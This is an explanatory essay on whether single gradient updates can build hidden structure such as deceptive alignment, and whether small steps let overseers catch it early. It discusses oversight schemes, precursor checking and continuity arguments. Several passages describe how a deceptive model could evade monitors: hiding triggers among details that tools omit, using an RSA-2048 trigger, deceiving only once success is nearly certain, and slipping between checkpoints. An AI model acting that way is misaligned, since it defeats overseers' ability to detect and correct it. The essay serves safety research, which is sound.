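# How Much Hidden Structure a Single Gradient Update Can Add to a Neural Network

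## What one training update does and what counts as hidden structure

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, the weights determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts all of them slightly, many thousands of times, so that the outputs fit a body of data better. Each round of adjustments is called an update, or gradient step.

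AI safety researchers ask how much a single update can change a neural network because developers cannot read most of what its weights encode. Some argue that if each update changes a network only slightly, an overseer could catch dangerous mechanisms while they are still crude. Whether they are right depends on what an update is and what kind of change they mean.

### The update rule

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how badly the network is doing. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions in a text. If the model gave that token a probability of 50%, the loss at that position is 0.69. If it gave 1%, the loss is 4.6.

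Each update uses only a single batch, a sample of the data, because computing the loss on all the data every time would take far too long. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, writes the full problem as minimising the average loss over all batches.

The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight. An entry gives the rate at which the loss on the batch would rise if that weight alone increased a little. Moving the weights against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, at least for a short enough move, and the learning rate scales how far they go:

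new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

In symbols, this is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ), where θ stands for all the weights, t is the number of updates so far, η is the learning rate, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the current batch.

Suppose a toy network has a single weight w, which starts at 2, and its loss is (w − 5)². The loss is then 9 and the gradient is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves w to 2.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. An update to a real network adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way.

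Most developers use a modified rule called Adam, which Zhang describes as the default for modern language models. Adam replaces the raw gradient with a running average of recent gradients and divides each weight's entry by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Kingma and Ba showed in *Adam* (2014) that, as a result, the learning rate roughly bounds how far any one weight moves in an update, however large or small the gradients are.

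The running average also makes each update depend on earlier batches. With a common setting for language models, the newest batch makes up only a tenth of the average. It keeps contributing to later updates with shrinking weight, and after seven updates it has made only about half of its total contribution to the average. An experimenter who looks only at the next update can therefore miss much of a batch's effect on a network trained with Adam.

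Warm-up means raising the learning rate step by step at the beginning of training. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) calls it ubiquitous. According to experiments in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024), its main benefit is that the network can then tolerate a larger learning rate. An update during warm-up can move the weights far less than one at the full learning rate, so the amount of change in one update varies.

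### Greedy updates and far-sighted models

The update rule is greedy because its formula contains the slope of the current loss but no term for later updates. It doesn't favour raising the loss now, even if that would allow a much lower loss a hundred updates later. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives both plain gradient descent and Adam from steepest descent on the current loss, so Adam is greedy too. Adam's running averages contain information from past batches, but none about future ones.

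A greedy update can still raise the loss. In the toy network, a learning rate of 1.1 would move w from 2 to 8.6, past the best value of 5, and the loss would rise from 9 to about 13. Kalra and Barkeshli give the threshold learning rate for plain gradient descent as 2 divided by the sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. For the toy network, the threshold is exactly 1. In their experiments with real networks, the loss often jumped when training crossed the threshold. The sharpness then dropped and training recovered, provided the learning rate was not too high.

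A myopic agent, by contrast, is a model that considers only the near future when it acts. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an AI safety forum, defines one version as an agent with a time discount rate of zero, so later reward has no effect on its decisions. The post's test case is a button that adds 1 point in the present episode and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that seeks only present reward should press it, though the post describes several kinds of reasoning that might lead such an agent not to.

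Greedy updates can produce a network that looks far ahead. Suppose a network is trained to predict the next move in games between strong chess players. Each update is computed only to lower the loss on the current batch of moves. But strong players choose moves for their consequences much later in the game, so a network that computes those consequences predicts the moves better. Updates reinforce that computation as soon as it lowers the loss.

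The term "myopic training" can also cause confusion. Safety researchers usually use it for training that rewards an agent only for the immediate results of each action, so it describes the reward rather than how the weights are updated. A developer can reward an agent for the outcome of a week-long project and still change its weights by greedy updates. Even myopic training in this narrower sense is not enough to produce a myopic agent, according to *Open Problems with Myopia*.

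### Four kinds of change

Suppose a developer trains a model to summarise contracts. Its summaries are accurate, except that they leave out the penalty clause when a contract contains the rare phrase "copper lantern". None of the developer's test contracts contains the phrase, so the tests don't reveal the omission.

Practically every update changes almost all of the model's weights, whether or not any of the changes has to do with the phrase. A difference between the weights before and after an update is therefore weak evidence of anything in particular.

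Tested behaviour is what the model does on the developer's own test contracts. These tests would not reveal the omission, because the phrase never appears in them. The loss curve, the most common record of training, is even less sensitive because it averages over so much data. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* warns that loss curves can miss changes on subsets of the data, and that a bump in the curve can come from a batch of gibberish as easily as from a new ability.

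Untested behaviour is what the model would do on inputs nobody has tried, including contracts containing "copper lantern". Almost every update shifts this behaviour slightly, because the model uses the same weights for many inputs. An update computed to improve the summary of a lease will also change the summaries of contracts outside the batch.

The remaining kind is internal change that does not yet affect any output. For example, the network might acquire units that respond to "copper lantern" while no later layer uses their response. Every summary would stay the same, even for contracts that contain the phrase, so only inspecting the network's internals could reveal the detector.

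Pure cases of this last kind are hard to document, but similar cases exist. ICLR Blogposts discusses a small network that learns addition modulo 113 (ordinary addition, except that the count returns to zero after 112). The network first fits the sums it has practised and only much later gets unseen sums right. On one explanation, it contains two competing subnetworks, one that memorises answers and one that does the arithmetic, and the arithmetic one takes over only after long training. If that is correct, the arithmetic subnetwork was present before the test score improved, though it may have had a small influence on the outputs all along.

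Hidden structure is internal machinery that does not show in the network's outputs on any tested input. It covers both the working "copper lantern" omission and the idle detector. Whether structure is hidden depends on which inputs have been tested, so adding one contract with the phrase to the test set would expose the omission. Testers cannot always supply the trigger, however. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, another forum post (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch procedure described above), proposes a model whose trigger is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge to codebreakers. A tester who does not know the factors cannot put them in a test.

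### Deceptive alignment

Most of the debate is about a form of hidden structure called deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it is trying to get through training with its own goals intact. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), whose glossary applies it to a model that pursues its own objective and has enough information about the training objective to appear to fit it better than it does. The definition relies on a distinction between the loss function that developers train a model on and the objective that the model learns to follow internally, which Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, set out on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers therefore cannot tell from a low loss alone which objective the model has learned.

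The contract model need not be deceptively aligned. It can omit something whenever a particular phrase appears without having goals or understanding training. Deceptive alignment requires a goal that extends past the end of training, knowledge that training is under way, and a way to tell when it is over.

Whether ordinary training would assemble these parts is disputed. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* argues that it would produce some of them, because a model that predicts text must predict text about gradient descent and so will learn how training works. The post also argues that a goal without a time limit is simpler than one restricted to the present episode, and so more likely to arise. A reader replied that long-term goals require sophisticated prediction of future outcomes, which training would not favor if it rewards only immediate results, and that the argument assumes the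 deception it is supposed to explain. The reply is much stronger against the claim about goals than against the claim about knowledge, since a model can learn how training works just by learning to predict text.

### Three questions about a single update

If much of the machinery may already be in place for innocent reasons, the question "how much can one update add?" is too coarse, because it combines three separate questions.

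One question is how far an update can change behaviour. For the contract model, this means how many summaries differ after the update, and by how much, on both tested and untested contracts.

Another question is how much new content an update can write into the weights. Suppose the model is to respond to "copper lantern" with a random string of 40 digits that it has never encountered. The network holds none of the string's roughly 133 bits of information beforehand, so training has to add them all, in one update or several.

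The third is how much existing content an update can switch on. Suppose instead that the model already has units that respond to "copper lantern", because the phrase occurred occasionally in its training text, and can already write a summary without the penalty clause, because some users ask for short summaries. Then only the link between the two is missing. An update might add very little new content to create that link, but it would change the model's behaviour on every contract containing the phrase.

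A large change in behaviour may need hardly any new content, and an update could in principle add new content without altering any output that anyone checks. A limit on one of the three quantities does not automatically limit the others, so anyone arguing that small updates cannot hide much has to specify which quantity is small.

### Updates and checkpoints

Evidence about training mostly comes from checkpoints, saved copies of the weights that are usually much more than one update apart. Pythia, a family of 16 language models from the research group EleutherAI, is a good example because its training is so fully documented. The models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights, are small and old by present standards. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that each model went through 143,000 updates, each using 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million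 tokens in total. The amount of text per update varies widely between projects. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), which studies training with very small batches, gives this amount as the number of sequences in the batch times their length.

The learning rate for the largest Pythia model was 0.00012. Kingma and Ba's rough bound implies that no single weight moved by much more than that in one update, although all of the model's roughly 12 billion weights could move at once. Over a thousand updates in the same direction, a weight could move about a thousand times as far.

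Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the starting weights, the weights after updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then the weights after every 1,000th update. The model card for *Pythia-70M* gives the same schedule. Of the 153 gaps between neighbouring checkpoints, 142 are 1,000 updates long. Only two are a single update long, and both are at the very start of training, when the network has barely begun to learn.

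Storage is one reason for the spacing. At two bytes per weight, a copy of the largest model takes up about 24 gigabytes, so saving a copy after each of the 143,000 updates would take roughly 3.4 million gigabytes. Biderman and colleagues released a script that reproduces the contents of every batch, so one could in principle rerun a stretch of training and save every step. An exact rerun from the middle would also require the weights and Adam's running averages at that point.

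When a study reports that an ability appeared "between checkpoints", the change may have happened in one update or built up over a thousand, and the checkpoints alone don't show which. Many studies use only some of the saved checkpoints, which widens the gaps. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) sampled the Pythia models at 20 points, with one gap of 64,000 updates, almost half of the training run. For another set of models in the same study, based on OpenAI's GPT-2, the last two samples are 144,000 updates apart, more than in Pythia's entire training run.

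## The argument that small steps let an overseer catch hidden structure early

An overseer (a person or system that checks a model for danger) can inspect a model after training or watch it during training. The argument for watching during training is that if each update adds only a little, any dangerous mechanism should first appear in a crude form, and the overseer can step in before it works well. This argument grew out of a 2019 disagreement about transparency tools, which are techniques for looking inside a model to see how it works.

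### The 2019 exchange

Several safety researchers had become hopeful that transparency tools would expose deceptive models. A forum post that year gave a reason for doubt. The post divided inspection into two stages. First, a tool T turns a model m into a description T(m), such as a chart or pseudocode. Then an overseer O reads the description and decides whether the model will deceive its users. The overseer cannot interpret the weights directly, so the verdict O(T(m)) depends on what the tool includes in the description.

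Suppose a network for recognising cars checks for dim light, which is useful because cars look different at night. If the developers are going to deploy the network at night, the same check could also trigger misbehaviour. A tool that must keep its description short might omit the check as a minor detail, and then even a very intelligent overseer would approve the network. A network that understood the tool could exploit this by placing its trigger among the kinds of details the tool tends to omit.

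The author did not think a better tool would help much. A tool that never omitted anything important could report whether the model was deceptive, leaving the overseer with nothing to do. The author preferred to train a single deception checker directly on models, but admitted that this is impossible if the overseer is human.

Evan Hubinger replied that he wanted an overseer to use the tools throughout training, so that training never produces a deceptive model. He agreed that there was little hope of exposing a model that was already deceptive and working to fool the tools. In his view, a model has to become non-myopic before it can become deceptive, so an overseer who notices the beginnings of long-range planning can intervene before deception develops. A model that understood training might also try to influence its own updates, which is another reason to inspect the whole run.

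Hubinger's reply sets a much weaker requirement for the tools. They can fail on many models, as long as training must pass through a model on which they work before it reaches any of those. He had made the same point earlier about using an old, trusted version of a model to check the new one. That check is sufficient if the new version cannot become able to deceive the old one between checks, even if the check would fail on some other possible models.

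Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with Hubinger, specifying that tools can prevent deception if training adds it slowly, so that the model does not suddenly become perfectly deceptive. Another reader questioned how anyone would train the proposed deception checker, since it was unclear what data to use and whether the checker would generalise to real models. The post's author conceded that monitoring the model during training would greatly improve safety, but still thought an overseer could catch a deceptive model afterwards unless the model was much smarter than the overseer.

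Shah's condition is about training, so better tools can't guarantee that it holds. It also depends on how often the overseer checks the network. Deception that takes 500 updates to develop would seem sudden to an overseer who checks only every thousand updates, even if it would seem gradual to one who checks after each update.

### Intermittent oversight

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training procedure. The survey starts with a simpler proposal, in which developers train an agent and inspect it before deployment. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has compared such an inspection to a mulligan in golf, because the developers can discard a bad model and start again. Hubinger thought it plausible that the inspection would catch a model that had learned a rough stand-in for the intended objective, but unlikely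 that it would catch a deceptive model. He concluded that the checks probably have to be part of training.

The oversight procedure builds on imitative amplification, in which a human answers questions with the help of a model M. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the two working together. Developers train M to imitate the pair's answers. The improved M then becomes the human's assistant, which gives M a better target to imitate, and the cycle repeats. Under intermittent oversight, a human with access to a previous version of the model inspects the current one whenever the target changes. The human looks for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour using transparency tools and inputs designed to provoke it.

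These inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model might start to obscure what it is doing. Since even early deception may be hard to spot directly, Hubinger suggested that the overseer verify a simpler condition that rules deception out, such as myopia. A myopic model, in Hubinger's sense, picks its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer a group of humans would give, without considering the output's consequences.

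The procedure guarantees that the overseer is at least as strong as any target the model has learned to imitate. But the model could become stronger than its target during training, for example by compressing what the human and assistant do into a more efficient form. Hubinger notes that the scheme needs such compression to be practical. When a reader asked how this fit with the guarantee, Hubinger answered that the guarantee compares the overseer only with the target, so it does not establish that the overseer is stronger than the model.

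Small updates could narrow this gap. If the model improves only slightly between inspections, it cannot become much more capable than an overseer who was its equal at the last inspection. But the procedure does not specify how many updates may pass between two changes of target, and enough small improvements add up to a large one. Hubinger adds that even a stronger overseer could miss deception, because it may be easier to hide than to find.

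The same reader asked whether a new model might weaken the checks on its successors. Hubinger replied that a human and an older model still carry out the inspection, but that he was mainly relying on the myopia check, since a myopic model would not try to weaken later checks. Protection against a stronger model therefore depends mainly on recognising a particular kind of model early, and only partly on the overseer's strength.

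### Gradient descent as the easier adversary

An overseer's findings can also feed back into training. In another of Hubinger's proposals, developers train the model to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This can make the overseer's tools less reliable, because an update can lower the estimate by making the model safer or by only making it look safer.

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, a 2022 forum post, describes eight levels of transparency that researchers might reach. At the lowest level, they understand individual components of a finished model. At higher levels, they can tell whether a given structure exists anywhere in the model, trace how it developed in training, and train a model against transparency tools without making them unreliable. The post illustrates this last ability with a model that cares about gold coins. If developers penalise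 the model whenever a tool detects this, the model may stop caring about the coins, or it may keep caring in a form the tool no longer detects.

Gradient descent can thus act as an adversary of the tools, although it has no aims of its own. The post judges it a much easier adversary than a deceptive model, which might reason as well as a human or better. Gradient descent is a simple process of individual, local steps, and researchers could understand those steps if they could trace how structures develop in training.

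Such a model would not need to know the tools or its own weights in detail. It could resolve to behave well until something very strange happens, and only then reconsider everything. It might keep this resolution in a database that it consults. The post compares this to a person who learns to think in ways that fool a lie detector.

The post offers its ranking as a guess because of two considerations against it. Gradient descent acts on the weights directly, while a model has less direct access to its own internals. Training also uses far more computing power than running the model does.

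The argument depends heavily on updates being "local", but an update is local only in the sense that it moves the weights a short distance. It still changes nearly all of them, and a short move of that kind is no easier to interpret than a long one. Small steps limit how much there is to explain about each update, but an overseer still needs a way to explain it. The post acknowledges this, since it makes the advantage conditional on tools that can trace the development of any structure anywhere in a model.

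In a related forum discussion, a commenter pointed out that an overseer who understood everything a model was doing and guided it with local updates would in effect be programming it by hand, and might do better to use ordinary programming methods. The early-warning argument is attractive because it seems to require much less understanding, only enough to recognise a few warning signs.

Progress on the tools may also fail to transfer between kinds of network. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the tech tree, guessed that researchers could quickly reach one of its upper levels for small networks that classify simple images such as handwritten digits, and asked whether that would help with language models. He also said that a different learning algorithm might replace gradient descent. In that case, the claim that the steps are simple might not hold, because it is about gradient descent's update rule.

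### Precursor checking

The middle levels of the tech tree involve a circular requirement. Some tools work only on non-deceptive models, so a developer must already know that a model is not deceptive to rely on them safely. The post's solution is precursor checking, in which the overseer looks for something that must come before deception. The tools then only have to work on models that are not yet deceptive.

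The post's example of a precursor is a long planning horizon. An overseer might find it hard to show that a model has no plan to trick its developers, but easier to show that the model plans only a short way ahead. If deception requires long-range plans, a short planning horizon would rule it out.

Watching for a precursor works only if a model can't become deceptive without it. If it can, the overseer will see no warning sign and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. The post raises this problem with its own example of a precursor, a long horizon. A model with a short horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself, and together they could behave much like a single model with a long horizon.

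A necessary precursor can still be useless as a warning sign. Deceptive alignment requires knowledge of training, but a test for that knowledge would flag practically every capable language model. Long-range planning has a similar drawback, because developers want it in a model meant to manage a week-long project.

A good precursor has to be necessary for the danger, rare in harmless models and present well before the danger is. In the contract model, the link between detecting "copper lantern" and leaving out the penalty clause is necessary for the omission, but the omission starts as soon as the link is strong enough to work. An overseer who looks only for a working link therefore gets no warning.

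The overseer also has to decide what to do after finding a precursor. Discarding the model is expensive, and training the precursor away may leave it in a form that the tools miss. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use its tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of data, which would be a very fine-grained kind of oversight. Its essay on the subject warns against fighting gradient descent, for example by removing from the gradient a direction that represents some concept. If the concept still helps the model fit the data, later updates may well build it in another direction that nobody is removing.

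### The capability-continuity argument

Another version of the early-warning argument relies on how a half-formed deceiver behaves, so nobody has to read the network's internals. It comes from the discussion of Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. The essay considers a powerful model called Alex, which a company trains with human feedback on many tasks. Cotra expected Alex to learn to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people who give the reward, while knowingly disregarding what they want wherever that would earn more. Her claim is about behaviour and leaves open what Alex ultimately values, so it covers more than deceptive alignment.

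A reader answered that gradient descent would have trouble getting there. With one step that the comment leaves implicit, the argument runs as follows:

1. Gradient descent follows a nearly continuous path through the space of possible networks, from a random network to one that no small change would improve.
2. Any ability that a test can measure changes continuously with the weights. This is the assumption of capability continuity.
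3. Manipulating supervisors is an ability of this kind. On the way to a skilled manipulator, training must therefore pass through a poor one, which fools careless supervisors but not careful ones.
4. Developers can penalise signs of manipulation so heavily that the poor manipulator earns less reward than a random network.
5. Gradient descent does not move to a network that earns less reward than the one it started from.
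6. So training never reaches the poor manipulator, and therefore never reaches the skilled one.

The reader described continuity as approximately true of almost every task studied so far. To supply the penalties, the reader suggested adversarial examples, honeypots (situations that offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave) and careful supervisors who step in at random, but warned that hardly anyone was taking such measures at the time. The argument is more modest than the claim that greedy updates cannot build deception at all, because it depends on developers imposing the penalties.

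In these debates, "continuity" can also mean gradual progress from one AI system to the next. The move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a discrete jump between products, but developers trained each model by small updates. We can therefore infer little about one kind of continuity from evidence about the other.

The penalty has to be very large. By the time a model can manipulate anyone, it can probably also write code and answer questions, and it earns reward for doing so. To make the model score below a random network, the penalty must cancel all of that reward. With a smaller penalty, manipulation on its own would still reduce the model's reward, but an update that improved several useful skills at once could also add a little manipulation. And because real updates sometimes raise the loss, training may cross a narrow loss barrier.

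In appendices to the essay on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra wrote that expecting a powerful model not to play the training game essentially means claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal. The continuity argument depends on such a claim, because it implies that training will settle on a model that earns less reward than a skilled manipulator would. Cotra wanted to see researchers correctly predict shortfalls like this many times before she took much comfort from such arguments. That seems a fair test, and researchers could apply it to harmless abilities by penalising a stage that training must pass through to reach the ability, then checking whether training gets past it.

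### Continuous but steep

Another reader objected that continuity in the mathematical sense is not much comfort if the slope suddenly becomes enormous. This is a serious problem for the argument as stated. A continuous function has no jumps, but it can rise by any amount over any distance, however short. The argument needs a limit on steepness. If s(θ) is the model's skill at manipulation with weights θ, and L is the greatest steepness of s anywhere along the way, then

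change in skill in one update ≤ L × distance the weights move.

Suppose a model's skill at manipulation runs from 0 to 1. Below 0.2 the model does not manipulate anyone, between 0.2 and 0.8 supervisors catch it, and above 0.8 it fools them all. If no update can raise skill by more than 0.001, the model needs at least 600 updates to get through the range in which supervisors catch it. But if skill rises a thousand times faster per unit of parameter change in that range, one update of the same length could take the model across it.

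Skill is a continuous function of the weights in both cases. Networks that manipulate poorly exist between the old weights and the new ones, as the argument requires, but training skips them. Nobody computes a reward for these networks, so nobody can penalize them.

The objector expected small weight changes to have large effects on ability, especially in models with memory, because these models learn a lot outside gradient descent. If a model keeps notes during a long task, an update that makes it slightly better at choosing what to write down also improves everything it later does with the notes, including how it chooses the next ones. The small update could then make a large difference in ability by the end of the task.

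The first commenter partly conceded the point and would not stake humanity's future on the assumption, but still thought it would be very surprising if a single update greatly increased capability, even in a model that learns a great deal between updates. Both people were arguing from expectation, and the first commenter said that empirical evidence would be welcome. They disagree about the size of L in real networks, which researchers can measure.

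### Skills without the behaviour

According to a further reply, capabilities do grow smoothly, but a model that manipulates badly need not appear along the way, because a model can gain an ability without using it. In the reply's scenario, Alex first acquires a crude picture of itself and its surroundings, along with a general ability to plan for reward. It then learns more about human psychology and its own training, and gets better at persuasion. Training rewards all of this because it helps with harmless work, such as correcting people's misunderstandings of a scientific subject.

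Alex sometimes considers deceiving its supervisors but rejects the idea, because it correctly judges that they would probably catch it. When its skills have improved enough that the risk looks small, Alex deceives people for the first time, and does it well.

Suppose Alex gains 1 extra point when it deceives successfully and loses 99 when it is caught. If deception succeeds with probability p, it raises Alex's score on average when p − 99(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.99. A single update that raises p from 0.989 to 0.991 barely changes Alex's ability, but it switches Alex's decision from not deceiving to deceiving in every situation of that kind.

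The same arithmetic weakens the case for heavy penalties. If the penalty for getting caught were only 1 point, Alex would try deception once p passed 0.5, and at first supervisors would catch it almost half the time. The 99-point penalty prevents these early failures but leaves the skill intact, so Alex first attempts deception when it is nearly certain to succeed. Penalties work as the continuity argument intends when they shape what the model is inclined to do, but they can backfire if the model already weighs them when deciding whether to deceive.

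The scenario assumes that Alex is actually trying to get reward and that it judges its own chances accurately. The reply's author admitted being confused about whether training would produce that goal. A model that overestimates its chances will try too early and get caught, and some forum writers expect such "sinister stumbles" to come first. But the scenario doesn't require capabilities to grow quickly or any single update to be unusual, so a limit on how fast capabilities grow does not rule it out.

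A precursor does appear when Alex considers deception and rejects it only because the plan would probably fail. The reply's author pointed out that an overseer who could reliably recognise this reasoning would have a better chance of preventing what follows. But by that stage the warning sign is inside the model's reasoning, so supervisors who watch only its behaviour will miss it. The continuity argument was meant to avoid the need for tools that read a model's internals, but this case requires them.

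### Three conditions

Small updates give an overseer reliable warning only if each one changes little of what matters. A small change in the weights doesn't guarantee this, and neither does a small amount of new content. In Alex's case, the knowledge, persuasive skill and planning are all in place before the last update, which adds almost nothing to them. The condition therefore has to cover how much existing structure an update can activate, which is much harder to limit than how much it can add.

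Precursors must also become visible before the model becomes good at concealment. Continuity does not guarantee this order, because two abilities can both grow smoothly and still appear in either order. The skills that would hide a deceptive plan are also largely the same ones that make a model useful to talk to. Better tools help by making precursors visible earlier. It also helps if the precursors form early and have few innocent uses.

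Finally, the overseer must compare versions of the model often enough that at least one comparison falls between the first visible precursor and competent concealment. The overseer can make that comparison later, perhaps with better tools, because a model that learns to hide its plans later in training cannot go back and hide them in a copy that the developers have already saved. But the developers must have saved a copy from that interval. In the example above, the model might spend only 600 updates in the range where supervisors can catch it. Most neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, so an overseer who had only those could have one copy from before the model manipulates anyone and the next from after it has learned to fool every supervisor.

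## Whether greedy updates can build structure that helps only when complete

The continuity argument depends on developers penalising a model whose deception is only partly developed. David Wheaton argued that training would rarely produce such a model, because each update is greedy and the early stages of deceptive alignment bring no reward. He estimated a less than 1% chance that deceptive alignment would arise by default in transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society.

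### Two properties that pay only together

Wheaton listed four properties that a model needs for deceptive alignment: it must pursue goals, have long-term goals, know about its training, and understand what its developers are training it to do. Wheaton counted a goal as long-term if it extends beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. The knowledge of training, which Wheaton called situational awareness, must include how the model's actions affect its later updates.

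The argument about gradients concerns long-term goals and situational awareness. A model that has long-term goals but doesn't know about training has no reason to perform well in training for the sake of those goals. A model that knows about training but cares only about the present episode gains nothing by keeping its goals intact through training. If a model has neither property, slightly increasing either one leaves its training score unchanged. Because the gradient treats each weight separately, Wheaton concluded that it would not point towards either property unless the model already had the other.

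In a toy formula, let *a* stand for the model's situational awareness and *h* for how far ahead its goals reach, both starting at 0, and suppose that playing along adds *a* × *h* to the training score. The slope with respect to *a* is *h*, and the slope with respect to *h* is *a*, so the gradient is 0 at the start, even though raising both to 0.1 together would add 0.01 to the score.

Wheaton added that longer-term goals reduce performance because they compete with the task at hand. If they reduce it by 0.05 × h, the slope with respect to h becomes a − 0.05. Updates then shorten the model's horizon when a is below 0.05 and lengthen it when a is above 0.05. So in this version the argument holds only as long as nothing else raises the model's awareness of its situation.

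Wheaton also replied that a model that is already aware should expect much more training, with close oversight for much of it. Extending its goals from one day to two would not take them past the end of that oversight, so playing along would be no more worthwhile than before, and the extension would still have a downside. In the formula, the benefit would stay at 0 until h passed a high threshold, so a gradient measured far below that threshold would give no information about what lies beyond it.

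Wheaton expected developers to train models for long-term goals eventually, but argued that by then a model would already have learned from text what following directions and behaving ethically involve, and updates would have directed its goals toward those concepts. The model's understanding might be flawed, but it could not pretend to share the developers' goal if it could not tell that goal from its own. A reader asked how accurate the understanding would have to be, since a poor enough version is just another wrong goal.

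### The objection from human goals

The same reader objected that if a short-sighted process cannot produce far-sighted goals, as the gradient argument implies, then evolution could not have produced people who care about what happens billions of years from now. Such people exist, although evolution shaped their ancestors through what happened to their genes over the next few generations.

Wheaton answered that evolution is less short-sighted than it looks, because the effects of genes continue indefinitely. Wheaton added that evolution tries many random variants at once and is not confined to tiny improvements, and that culture also shapes human values. The point about random variation is stronger than the one about lasting effects, because random variation is a real difference between evolution and gradient descent. Against the point about lasting effects, Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming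 AIs* (2023) observes that evolution has been running for only a few billion years, yet some people try to influence events trillions of years away.

The human case shows that a process can create far-sighted goals without rewarding far-sightedness. *Scheming AIs* describes one way this may happen. People start with a mix of impulses and short-term values, reflect on what they really want, and sometimes settle on a goal with no time limit. Carlsmith doubted that this was a good forecast for AI, since many reflective people choose short-term goals. The example still undermines any claim that long-term goals can arise only if training rewards them, but it doesn't affect Wheaton's narrower claim that the gradient does not point towards them.

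### Hubinger's short modification

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* reached nearly the opposite conclusion by starting from a model that already has most of the parts. Early in training, the model learns how the world works and picks up rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as an unreliable detector for gold coins. Hubinger expected the model's knowledge of the world to grow faster than the stand-ins improve, because on hard tasks most of the early gains come from understanding the world. That knowledge includes the training process, since a model that acts in the world needs information about its own situation.

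The model then knows more about what its developers want than it uses when it acts. Training can raise the score by closing this gap, and Hubinger compared three ways of doing so:

- Updates could correct the stand-ins until they match the intended goal. This takes many small corrections, each worth less than the one before.
- Updates could replace the stand-ins with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of the intended goal. The pointer is hard to get right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a human raises it.
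- Updates could leave the stand-ins as they are and remove their time limit. A model that wants gold coins for ever, and understands training, can work out that it should do what the developers want for now.

Hubinger considered the last change to be the shortest because training would not have to build a connection between the model's knowledge of the training goal and its actions. The model's existing ability to plan would provide that connection. Such a change would add very little to the weights but activate much of what they already contain.

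Wheaton and Hubinger therefore disagree about the starting point as much as about gradient descent. Wheaton's case is strongest when both properties are missing, while Hubinger assumes that training has already produced situational awareness and planning. But a change that is short to describe isn't necessarily one that small updates can make. A listener asked Hubinger whether a pointer could replace the stand-ins incrementally, and Hubinger answered that a new circuit could gradually take over from the old ones as it proved more accurate. This is plausible for the pointer, which can be slightly useful when it has slight influence, but Hubinger did not similarly explain how a goal could gradually lose its time limit.

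### Carlsmith on incremental change

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model might acquire a goal that reaches beyond the episode. The goal might arise for reasons unrelated to deception. For example, a model that solves maths problems may care whether a problem gets solved, regardless of when. Or training might create the goal because having it leads the model to play along with training, which raises its score.

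Greedy updating is an obstacle only to building structure that gives no benefit until it is complete. *Scheming AIs* asks whether a continuous path leads from a short-term goal to a long-term one, with every tiny change along it raising the reward. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It is hard to think of a tiny adjustment to his synapses that would make him devote himself to the distant future, because his goals may not be separate enough from the rest of his mind to be replaced on their own. If a model's goals are as entangled with its habits and skills, training has to change much more than the time span those goals cover.

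Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, applied this question to Hubinger's gold coins example. There, the limit on the model's time horizon disappears in one change, rather than the horizon growing step by step with a gain in reward each time. It's unclear that the gradient would reflect the benefit of that change. Carlsmith called this a relatively strong objection to accounts in which training creates the goal for the sake of deception, but would not rule them out, because people have trouble judging what small improvements can reach in a space with billions of dimensions. Similarly, many people once thought that eyes could not evolve because half an eye seemed useless.

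An intermediate case fits gradient descent much better. A long-term drive might appear by accident among many other drives and cause a little deceptive reasoning. If that reasoning raises the reward slightly, updates will strengthen it, and each increase in its influence raises the reward further. Greedy updates then only have to amplify structure that already works.

Developers have some defence against goals that arise by accident. Before a model understands its situation, they can give it chances to sacrifice reward now for more gold coins later, and train against that choice. Carlsmith gave several reasons this might fail. Developers may not think of every such goal or know when the model becomes aware of its situation. A model that has learned to predict text may be close to that awareness from the start, and a long-term goal can also appear after the model becomes aware.

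These arguments assume that the path training takes affects which model it produces. If long training reaches much the same model from any starting point, the final model's properties determine the outcome, and obstacles along one path matter little. Hubinger leaned slightly towards that view, and argued that training might produce a deceptive model in that case too, because a deceptive model's goal can be very simple.

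### A product with no partial credit

Mathematicians have studied a simple version of this problem, in which a network must learn a function whose parts are useless separately. Each input is a long list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each randomly set to +1 or −1. The correct output is x₁·x₂·x₃, and the network must learn which three numbers matter. A function like this is called a parity because its output depends only on whether the number of −1s among the relevant numbers is even or odd.

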